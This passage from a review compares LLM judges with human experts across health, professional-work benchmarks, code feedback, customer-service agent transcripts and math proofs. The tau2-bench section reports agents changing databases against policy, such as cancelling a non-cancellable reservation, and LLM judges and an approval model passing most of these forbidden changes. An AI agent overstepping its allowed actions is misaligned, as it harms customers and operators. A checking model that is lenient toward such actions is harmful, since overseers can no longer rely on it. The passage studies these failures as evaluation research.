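Each field has only 25 comparisons, and telling GPT-4 to act as an expert improved the result by one comparison in each. The 68% is 17 out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 83%. This sample is too small to show that GPT-4 agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. The results for the narrower questions are even less certain because each category has only about ten comparisons.

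The experts' explanations are more informative than the percentages. The experts objected most seriously to harmful content that GPT-4 had overlooked. One psychologist wrote "Response A is bad. Like harmful, bad" about an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected that an answer to someone with diabetes did not stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated details from the answers and noted how well the answers followed the request.

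The experts and GPT-4 also judged clarity differently. GPT-4 tended to rate detailed answers as clear. The experts preferred short answers in plain language, and one psychologist pointed out that too much information could worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 and the experts agreed more on tone and on the value of referring people to a professional.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that language models share the preferences of lay people, who provide most of the feedback used to train the models. Chen and colleagues later found some support for this. On their three simpler datasets, GPT-4 agreed with the joint verdict of two people without medical training on 64% of pairs, and with the majority verdict of experts on 51%. A 2026 study with newer judges and a detailed rubric suggests the opposite.

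### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers scored nine behaviours in each response and grouped them into three factors: Soothe (comfort and reassurance), Reframe (offering another way to see the situation) and Endorse (agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who is to blame).

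Two raters from a professional counselling program and two LLM judges, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same 60 responses. The first three rows of the table give the published weighted kappas. The last two rows give estimates, calculated by treating kappa as a correlation in the formulas for agreement with an average.

| | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
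| Qwen with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Another expert with that average (estimate) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| A perfect judge with that average (estimate) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

On Endorse, the judges scored 0.63 and 0.65, and the experts scored 0.40. The judges were compared with an average, which is an easier target than the individual expert used for the 0.40, so Chi and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a win for the judges. The fairer threshold is the estimated score for another expert, about 0.48.

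The judges exceed that threshold too, but the threshold is very uncertain. With only 60 responses, the 95% interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. If the true value were 0.64, another expert's agreement with the average would be about 0.71, higher than either judge's. The experts' disagreement also makes their average a weak standard. If two trained people often differ about whether a response endorses the user's view, matching their average doesn't show that a judge identifies endorsement better than they do.

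On Soothe and Reframe, where the experts' agreement provides a firmer standard, both judges fall below the estimate for another expert. The figures for Endorse could also be lower on an ordinary sample. The researchers used Qwen's scores to select responses with both low and high levels of endorsement, and a wider range of quality usually raises agreement.

The study also included 94 lay people, who used a simplified version of the rubric. The judges' agreement with the lay average was only 0.30 to 0.42. Some of the gap between this and their agreement with the experts is noise, because each response had only about three lay ratings and lay people agreed poorly with one another. After a rough correction for that noise, the judges still agree more with the experts than with lay people on Soothe and Reframe, but not clearly on Endorse.

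Endorsement was particularly hard for lay people to spot. Their majority verdict missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts marked. They also rated the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, although the judges found more endorsement in the friend versions. A developer who checked a judge only against users' helpfulness ratings would not learn whether it could detect endorsement.

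### Which clinical judgments produce agreement

In the studies Li and colleagues reviewed, agreement was generally high when the judge had a narrow question and the evidence to answer it. One judge checked 13,290 statements in accounts of hospital stays and agreed with clinicians on 89%. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.88 when rating the quality of medical images. Agreement was lower for open-ended counselling, at 73% in one study. In another, the correlation between GPT-4o's and experts' safety ratings of counselling responses was only 0.48.

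However, agreement was sometimes high on emotional topics and low on factual ones. DeepSeek-R1's scores correlated at 0.94 with experts' on one dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric, and the two counselling raters agreed well on whether a response was soothing. The lowest percent agreement in the review, 66%, came from a factual task in which GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a link between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or simply wrong. The differences between those options are subtle.

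Missing information also causes more disagreement than uncertain medical knowledge does. HealthBench's physicians had labelled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous. They split on 13.4% of cases where only the medical knowledge was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. The labels explain only about 3% of the variance in disagreement, so they don't reliably predict whether physicians will split on a given case.

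The themes with the most disagreement fit this pattern. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about seeking more context and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. In the first, a clinician must decide how much they need to know before answering, and in the second, how much risk justifies sending someone to hospital. Physicians who agree on the facts can still set these thresholds differently. A judge that has learned one physician's threshold will then disagree with physicians who set it differently, unless the rubric states the threshold.

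## Professional work graded against expert rubrics

A financial model, a legal memo or a research codebase takes far longer to check than a health answer, which a clinician can read in a minute or two. Two experts who have studied the same work may also care about different parts of it. Some benchmarks of professional work have graders choose between whole deliverables. Others break the grade into dozens of small criteria, which experts and judges can apply much more consistently, but a list of criteria can miss much of what makes the work good.

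### GDPval: comparing whole deliverables

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares whole pieces of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, and take a professional seven hours on average. One task is to draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band, with an icon for every amplifier and microphone and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The testing company Artificial Analysis reproduces this task on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page.

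For the 220 public tasks, professionals from the same occupation read each request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human expert.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues scored agreement as 1 when the grader and an expert gave the same verdict, 0.5 when only one of them called a tie, and 0 when they preferred opposite deliverables. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement between individual raters.

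The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that always preferred the human's work would agree with experts at least 52.4% of the time. Even Claude Opus 4.1 lost that share of its comparisons. The experts beat this baseline by at most about 18 points, and the automated grader by at most about 13.

Agreement was highest on the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement will therefore tend to fall as models improve, both among experts and between experts and the grader. The grader also agreed less with experts on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models. The grader had no internet access and could run only Python, which is partly why OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend grading by human experts.

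### GDPval in 2026

OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task for each model, which comes to about 2,000 hours of professional time per model on the public tasks. Outside researchers have used LLM judges instead. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how long tasks take people, had Gemini 3 Pro score each deliverable from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 as success. The judge had no human deliverable to compare against, and the paper describes the scores as at best a proxy for expert preferences.

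Artificial Analysis runs the best-known version, GDPval-AA, in which judges compare different models' deliverables. An early version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version draws one judge per comparison from a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The results produce Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

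In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rating, 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the three were effectively tied. The fifteenth entry, at 1730, was clearly behind. These ratings don't show whether the models outperform professionals, because the comparisons include no human work. The 65.7% agreement figure doesn't apply to these ratings, because it comes from a different grader that compared weaker models' work with people's.

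GDPval looks much closer to saturation when a judge grades it with a rubric. OpenAI has released expert-written criteria for the public tasks, and *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 88% of the available points. A rubric score has a maximum, but comparisons can still distinguish between models as long as one deliverable is better than another. Artificial Analysis now reports GDPval-AA separately from its main index of model ability, which uses newer tests of professional work.

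### Why small criteria raise agreement

A rubric consists of many specific questions that experts would probably answer the same way. Two sound technicians could easily disagree about which of two stage plots is better, but they would probably agree on whether a plot numbers the monitors counterclockwise from stage right, as the task requires.

MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark, has 200 tasks involving drawings, maps, scans and other visual files. Each task has a rubric of 71 criteria on average, with weights from 1 to 5. Singh and colleagues had three experts independently grade one deliverable for each of 50 tasks. They used GDPval's formula to measure agreement, weighting each criterion by its importance.

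| Agreement | Two experts | Judge and an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, which deliverable is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| MKA, whether a criterion is met | 99.8% | 96.2% |

The judge was GPT-6 Luna, working as an agent. It opened the files, viewed the pages as images and ran code to inspect things not visible in the page images, such as spreadsheet formulas. It did not see the task's source files, because each criterion states the expected value or property. The experts did see them, so the high agreement also shows that the criteria were usually enough to grade the work without the source files.

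The experts' 99.8% is unusually high, even for individual criteria. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the factual nature of their rubrics, which specify computed values, tolerances and required fields. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria. Chance explains little of the judge's result (its kappa was 0.91), but the judge was still noticeably less accurate than the experts. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts marked as failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts marked as passed. In some of the wrong passes, the judge credited a correct value that appeared in the deliverable even though the model's final answer was different.

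Rubrics also help models grade simpler work. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared several models' grades with human grades on 1,200 student answers. Adding a structured rubric improved every model's agreement with the human grades, and a version of Gemini agreed most closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.886.

However, splitting a grade into criteria isn't enough if the criteria still need interpretation. The physicians who checked HealthBench's criteria disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling et al., 2026) found a similar problem in grading workplace skills. In that study, 188 young adults worked on group tasks with AI teammates, and two education specialists rated how well each person resolved conflicts and managed the project. The specialists used a detailed rubric with four levels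 and an option for too little evidence.

Even after several rounds of calibration, the specialists' kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.64. A rater based on Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Unlike a new human rater, it used 20 Gemini ratings of each of the participant's turns and a regression, fitted to the specialists' own scores, that turned those ratings into a score for the whole conversation. Globerson and colleagues tested the regression on conversations left out of the fitting, so the result isn't circular. It shows that a model can learn to reproduce these two raters' scores, but not that it can judge collaboration independently. Only about 90 conversations had ratings from both specialists, and the study graded people's behaviour, not work by AI systems.

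### PaperBench: a rubric in the form of a tree

Grading research code can require hundreds of checks. PaperBench, published by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. The researchers wrote each paper's rubric with that paper's authors, who knew which details the results depended on.

Each rubric is a tree. The top represents the whole replication, the branches represent its main parts, and the leaves are requirements small enough to grade as pass or fail. A leaf might check whether the code implements a particular method, whether an experiment runs, or whether its results match the paper's. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and repeating this calculation up the tree gives the replication's score.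 In 2025, the best agent scored 21.0%.

OpenAI tested the judge separately on replication attempts that people had already graded on each of the rubric's lowest-level criteria. The judge, based on o3-mini, reached an F1 of 0.83 against the human grades. F1 is calculated here as if the human grades were all correct, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing what a second expert would have scored against the same grades.

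Agreement on the leaves also doesn't show how accurate the final score is, because some leaves count far more than others. Suppose a tree has two equally weighted branches, one with two leaves and the other with 50, and the leaves within each branch are equally weighted. Each leaf on the first branch is worth 25% of the final score, while each leaf on the second is worth 1%. A judge that got only the two leaves on the first branch wrong would be right on 50 of the 52 leaves, or 96%, but its final score could be off by 50 percentage points.

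### LifeSciBench: criteria from working scientists

*LifeSciBench*, which OpenAI released in June 2026, tests research work in biology and drug development. Liu, Ho and colleagues recruited 173 scientists with doctorates and at least two years in industry to write its 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria. Each criterion had to cover a single point and be checkable from the response alone. Reviewers made sure that no criterion demanded anything the question hadn't asked for.

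Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review and needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists. This makes the grading more consistent, but it also removes questions that specialists disagree on, which are common in research.

In OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026), a response passes if it earns 70% of the points. The best model, GPT-Rosalind, averaged 57.6% and passed 36.1% of the time, while GPT-5.5 averaged 51.9% and passed 25.7% of the time. GPT-Rosalind therefore led by about six points in average score and ten points in pass rate. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. *Introducing LifeSciBench* cites such partial success as a reason to report both measures.

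To validate the grader, Liu and colleagues had independent experts score a sample of responses with the same rubrics, then compared these scores with the automated ones, both as percentages and as passes or fails. The design is sensible, but the preprint doesn't report the results, so there is no published figure for how closely the grader agrees with experts. A separate panel of 453 scientists reviewed the tasks and, in 98.3% of ratings, agreed that they were realistic. This supports the choice of tasks but is not evidence about the grader.

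### From criteria to a pass

To see why the pass-or-fail comparison matters, suppose an expert and an LLM judge grade a memo on whether a customer can cancel a contract if the supplier is sold. The rubric has ten criteria worth 20 points in total, and the pass mark is 70%.

| Criteria | Points | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven on parties, dates and relevant clauses | 10 | All met | All met |
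| Two on notice periods | 4 | Neither met | Neither met |
| One on whether the customer can cancel | 6 | Not met | Met |
| Total | 20 | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
| Result | | Fail | Pass |

The expert and the judge agree on nine of the ten criteria, with a kappa of 0.74. But they disagree on the most important one, so the expert fails the memo and the judge passes it. Weighting agreement by points, as Singh and colleagues do, would lower it from 90% to 70% and give some warning that the verdicts might differ. Even with equal weights, a single disagreement can change the result if the work is close to the pass mark.

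Total scores can also agree better than single criteria, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Globerson and colleagues tested this with a creativity task in which students designed a news segment. On single items, scored from 0 to 2, a Gemini-based grader and experts had a kappa of 0.66. Their total scores for the 180 test submissions correlated at 0.88. Kappa and correlation aren't directly comparable, but the correlation shows that the grader ranked students in nearly the same order as the experts. In MKA, the judge's and the experts' task scores correlated at 0.966. Neither correlation shows how often the judge would agree with the experts on who passes at a particular pass mark.

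The strictest pass mark requires a response to meet every criterion. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, uses it in a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks with over 75,000 criteria. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task in which the agent must review the documents for a fictional $458 million acquisition and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that the task's writers planted in the documents. All-or-nothing grading makes sense for this work because one missed clause can make a memo dangerous to rely on.

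All-or-nothing scoring is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Artificial Analysis runs a version of Harvey LAB with 120 private tasks, whose rubrics have a median of 55 criteria. If the judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that a deliverable met, the rate in the MKA study, and these errors were independent, a flawless deliverable would pass all 55 criteria only 31% of the time (0.979⁵⁵). It would pass 89% of the time if two misses were allowed. Real errors probably cluster in certain deliverables, which would make the problem less severe. Still, the top score of 20.8% in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* could partly reflect errors by the judges rather than the models. Artificial Analysis also reports results that allow one or two misses, while Singh and colleagues chose not to report an all-or-nothing score for MKA.

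### What the criteria leave out

Rubric graders have advantages besides high agreement. A rubric shows why a deliverable lost points, and experts can inspect and correct it. It also limits how much a judge can reward length or a confident tone, because the judge must find something specific for each point. But agreement can't show whether a rubric omits something important, just as it couldn't reveal HealthBench's faulty criteria.

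One of LifeSciBench's published rubrics is for a task about experiments on a possible Alzheimer's drug in mice with transplanted human immune cells. The task is to judge whether the results are enough to support the drug, and to assess both the strength of the evidence and its main limitations. The rubric has 11 criteria worth 72 points in total. Ten of them, worth 67 points together, reward naming particular limitations, and the other, worth 5, rewards concluding that the experiments are not sufficient. No criterion rewards assessing the evidence's strengths.

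The grade mostly measures whether a response gives the same reasons as the rubric's writer. A response that listed all ten limitations but concluded that the evidence was sufficient would score 93% and pass easily, while one that reached the right conclusion for sound reasons not in the rubric could score 7%. Few responses would be that extreme, since a scientist who recognised all ten would be unlikely to endorse the experiments.

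When Harvey asked lawyers to compare pairs of comprehensive responses, they named invented facts as a main reason for preferring one over the other. Comparing whole responses revealed a gap in the original rubrics, which checked whether a memo contained the required points, so a memo could include them all and still misstate the documents. Artificial Analysis and Harvey fixed this by adding a separate check. One model lists possible false statements, a second tries to rule them out, and any serious one that remains reduces the task's score to zero.

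Experts may also disagree about what belongs in the rubric, and a study that gives everyone the same rubric cannot measure that disagreement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a model wrote the rubrics and an LLM judge applied them, while human graders independently wrote and applied their own. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of only 0.54, and the judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. The paper describes the agreement as close to that among the human graders, so the humans evidently differed considerably too. When the graders later saw the automated results, they found 96% of the scores acceptable or mainly acceptable. People may accept a grade they would not have given, so such approval is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

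Results on GDPval also suggest that meeting the criteria is only part of quality. Gemini 4 Carbon earned 88% of the rubric points but ranked fourteenth on GDPval-AA with a rating of 1733. The gap between its rating and the leading model's implies that the judges would prefer the leader's work about 68% of the time. However, the leader may also meet more of the criteria, and because the judges are LLMs, the result could reflect their preferences more than real quality. Scores from the two kinds of grading can also move in opposite directions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it met every criterion on 31% of attempts at a test of professional documents, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its GDPval-AA rating, however, was about 45 points lower than the older model's. The two tests use different tasks, which could also explain the opposite results.

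Some benchmarks now combine rubrics with comparisons. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase*, a rubric checks whether the work follows the instructions and reaches the right conclusions, while comparisons assess the depth of the analysis and the presentation. Adding comparisons covers more of what professionals care about, but it relies on the kind of judgment on which GDPval's experts agreed only 70.8% of the time.

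GDPval's public tasks offer a way to measure how much the criteria miss, because they have both expert-written rubrics and a record of which deliverables experts preferred. Researchers could grade the compared deliverables with the rubrics and count how often the preferred one scores higher. If human experts did the grading, any mismatch would come from the rubrics or from differences between experts. Repeating the grading with an LLM judge would then show how much the judge's errors add.

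## Proofs, programs and agent transcripts: judgments that can be checked

Expert opinion is usually the only standard for judging the quality of a summary or a memo. Mathematics, programming and database work offer a firmer standard. A proof either has a gap or it doesn't, and an expert who overlooks the gap is mistaken. These tasks can therefore show whether a judge is right and what kind of mistakes it makes. JudgeBench, which pairs a right answer with a wrong one, measures only how often a judge errs, because the judge always has to prefer one of the two. A judge that grades one output at a time can also be lenient, meaning that it passes incorrect work.

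### Feedback on faulty programs

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore measured how lenient LLM judges are. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. The same models then judged all the feedback. Human experts checked every piece of feedback from six of the models. They counted feedback as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Harmless extras, such as an explanation of what the code does, counted as valid.

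Most of the judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught the highest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but recognised the lowest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

The experts checked 5,973 pieces of feedback and found 453 of them invalid, or about 7.5%, so a judge can miss most of the invalid feedback and still agree with the experts nearly all the time. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 925 are valid.

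| | Typical judge (96% and 25%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback passed, of 925 | 888 | 775 | 925 |
| Invalid feedback caught, of 75 | 19 | 40 | 0 |
| Agreement with experts | 90.7% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0 |

Agreement is highest for the program that ignores its input and lowest for the judge that catches the most mistakes. Kappa shows that the program's high agreement is misleading, but the two judges have nearly the same kappa even though they make very different kinds of errors.

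Leniency also makes models look more alike than they are. The experts accepted 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's feedback and 86.5% of GPT-4's. A judge with the typical error rates would pass 95.0% and 93.2%, shrinking a gap of nearly nine points to less than two. Someone who saw only the judge's scores might conclude that the task was saturated. Researchers can correct such scores, but only after measuring the judge's error rates against human labels.

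Adding more judges did not help much. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback, though they chose the threshold of four using the same human labels. If each judge had noticed a quarter of the mistakes independently of the others, a majority would have caught only about 4% of them. The actual rate was 19.2%, so the models largely notice and overlook the same mistakes.

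All of these judges are now old: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.5, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5. The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded answers from a small model that helps students with policy questions. GPT-5.4's average correctness score was 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.24 from human raters, and the weighted kappa was only 0.14. But in the MKA study of professional work, where each criterion specified exactly what to look for, GPT-6 Luna was rarely lenient.

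### Agents that change a database

An agent's work can be harder to judge than feedback on a program, because a polite, fluent transcript may contain one action the agent should never have taken. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied this with tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records in a database. A written policy sometimes requires it to refuse a request.

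The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database state and the actions the task required with an answer key. A company with real customers has no such key, so it may use an LLM judge that reads the transcript. Im ran 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. GPT-4.1 mini then judged every transcript twice.

The judge gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of episodes but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed. A program that passed every episode would have agreed with the benchmark on 53.4%. Much of the judge's consistency could also be due to chance, because a judge that passes about 95% of episodes will repeat its verdict about 90% of the time by chance alone.

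This judge was somewhat more lenient than those in the student-program study, catching 8% of the failures, but its low agreement doesn't mean that it behaved very differently. Its leniency lowered agreement so much because nearly half of the episodes were failures. If only 7.5% had been, its agreement with the benchmark would have been 92%.

### What the human labels added

A disagreement between a judge and an answer key doesn't show which of them is wrong. Im and a colleague therefore independently labelled 120 episodes without seeing any automated verdict. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and the main results held when Im left out every label decided that way.

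The benchmark's scoring matched the human verdict on the customer's request in an estimated 81.8% of episodes, compared with 58.4% for the judge. In almost all of its errors, the judge passed work that the annotators rejected. The benchmark failed work that the annotators accepted in about 11% of all episodes and passed work that they rejected in another 7%.

The annotators also confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had changed the database against policy, and the judge passed all 11. In one, a customer asked an airline to cancel a reservation that couldn't be cancelled under the policy, and the agent cancelled it. Im then gave judges the full transcript, since the original input had cut long ones short, and tested two stronger models.

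| Judge or check | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct episodes failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule uses no model. It fails an episode if the task called for a database change and none took place, or if one took place that the task didn't call for. It caught all 11 forbidden changes because Im counted an episode only if the agent made a change the task didn't call for, which is what the rule detects. The rule also takes one fact from the answer key, while the judges had to work out from the conversation whether a change was allowed.

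A fairer test covers all 53 episodes in which the annotators disapproved of the agent's decision about the database. The rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. The rule mostly missed cases where the task called for a change but the agent made the wrong one. GPT-4.1 mini caught at most nine in any configuration, so its leniency doesn't depend on how Im defined a forbidden change.

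Eleven cases are too few for precise rates. A judge that misses all 11 could still catch up to 28% of such changes in the long run. The policy's effect on GPT-5.6 Sol is much clearer. With the policy in its prompt, it marked 51 of the 53 bad episodes as failures, but also 40 of the 55 good ones. This may be partly because the annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state and forgive missteps that the agent later corrected, while a judge reading the policy literally might not forgive them.

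Compliance with the policy was the hardest question for people too. Even after a meeting to align their criteria, the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.31. None of the four evaluators that Im ran on all the episodes matched the annotators' final labels better than a rule that called every episode compliant. Checking a database record is easy, but deciding whether the agent followed a policy written in ordinary language can still require interpretation.

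Missing evidence can also make a model too strict. In some episodes, GPT-4.1 mini had to approve each change before the agent could make it. It rejected one customer's legitimate order change five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The software showed the model only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950.

### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

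A judge given the policy must still work out what the agent should have done. Giving it a correct answer removes most of that work. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by having people label 1,200 language model answers as correct or incorrect. Some of the questions came from business and finance, such as one on how three methods of reporting a company's ownership interests compare.

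The judges could agree well with people overall and still do poorly on the questions they couldn't answer themselves. Some questions may be hard both to answer and to grade, so this alone doesn't show that the judges' ignorance is the cause. The researchers' other result is stronger evidence because they changed only what the judges saw. Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person improved their agreement with the human labels. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, did better with these references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

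When the answer is short, grading it against a reference can be little more than matching. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare final answers to olympiad problems with the correct ones. It rejected 274 of the 275 answers that people had marked wrong and accepted 517 of the 525 they had marked right. Proofs are much harder to match, because a correct proof may look nothing like the reference and a wrong one may differ from it in a single line.

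### Grading olympiad proofs

The same paper introduced IMO-Bench, Google DeepMind's collection of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and reported two very different results for proof graders. In the first test, a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines. The average scores it gave 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. In the second test, models sorted 1,000 proofs into four grades, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. OpenAI's o3 did best, giving the same grade as the experts on 54.0% of the proofs, compared with 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 25% expected from guessing.

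Luong and colleagues attribute the difference to the missing context and to averaging, since each model's score covered 30 problems. The wide spread in the models' scores also helped, as experts gave them between 2.9% and 65.7% of the points on the advanced problems. Across 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. The grader sometimes missed serious logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route, so the researchers recommend using it alongside human graders.

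Isolating what a reference contributes requires varying the context while keeping the proofs the same. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) did this with 435 proofs that three models wrote and experts graded from 0 to 7. The table shows how many points too high each judge's grades were on average.

| Shown with the problem and proof | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
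|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | +0.92 | +1.03 | +2.58 | +2.61 |
| Reference solution | +0.48 | +0.80 | +2.45 | +1.89 |
| Marking scheme | −0.38 | −0.18 | +0.42 | +1.00 |
| Both | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.73 | +1.82 |

All four judges were lenient when given only the problem and the proof. A reference solution helped, but a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step, helped more. Part of the scheme's advantage is probably that the experts graded with the same schemes, so a judge given one can match their partial credit more closely even if it is no better at finding errors.

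With both aids, o3 came within one point of the experts' grade on 76.5% of the proofs, up from 49.5% with neither. Two experts came within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one expert graded. o3 therefore agreed with the experts clearly less often than they agreed with each other, even though it was compared against grades they had settled in discussion, which are easier to match.

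### Proof graders in 2026

Newer models still fall short of expert agreement on proofs with subtle errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, producing 48 flawed proofs. Such proofs are hard to grade because most of the text is still sound. Two experts had a weighted kappa of 0.76. The tested models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them.

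GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 8B agreed more closely with the experts without the reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the solution and invented things instead. Not all the judges were lenient. With the reference and marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 gave about two points too many on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few. Small differences between models mean little with only 48 proofs, but these two clearly erred in opposite directions.

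The results are better when proofs are graded only pass or fail. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive open models grade the 1,000 proofs from IMO-Bench, this time with reference solutions. A proof passed if it earned at least six of the seven points. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results.

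| Judge | Agreement with experts | Good proofs passed | Bad proofs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.1% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 89% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81% | 90% |
| Pass only if all three agree | 87.9% | 78% | 93% |
| A program that fails everything | 65.9% | 0% | 100% |

These judges caught far more of the bad work than the judges in the student-program study did. Because about two thirds of the proofs were bad, leniency also visibly lowered the judges' agreement with the experts, and Gemma, the most lenient of the three, agreed with them least. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof caught the most bad proofs, but the experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three passed.

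On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85.5% and 84.0% agreement, no better than the best cheap judges, though their scores followed the experts' ranking more closely. Grayzel contrasts this with a study by Naik and colleagues, in which judges had no reference and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than the strongest models. The comparison suggests that a reference partly makes up for a judge's weaker mathematical ability. Progress between model generations also looks modest when the judge has a rubric based on reference solutions. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades for 90 proofs correlated with human grades at 0.742, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.766.

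### When a reference makes the judge too strict

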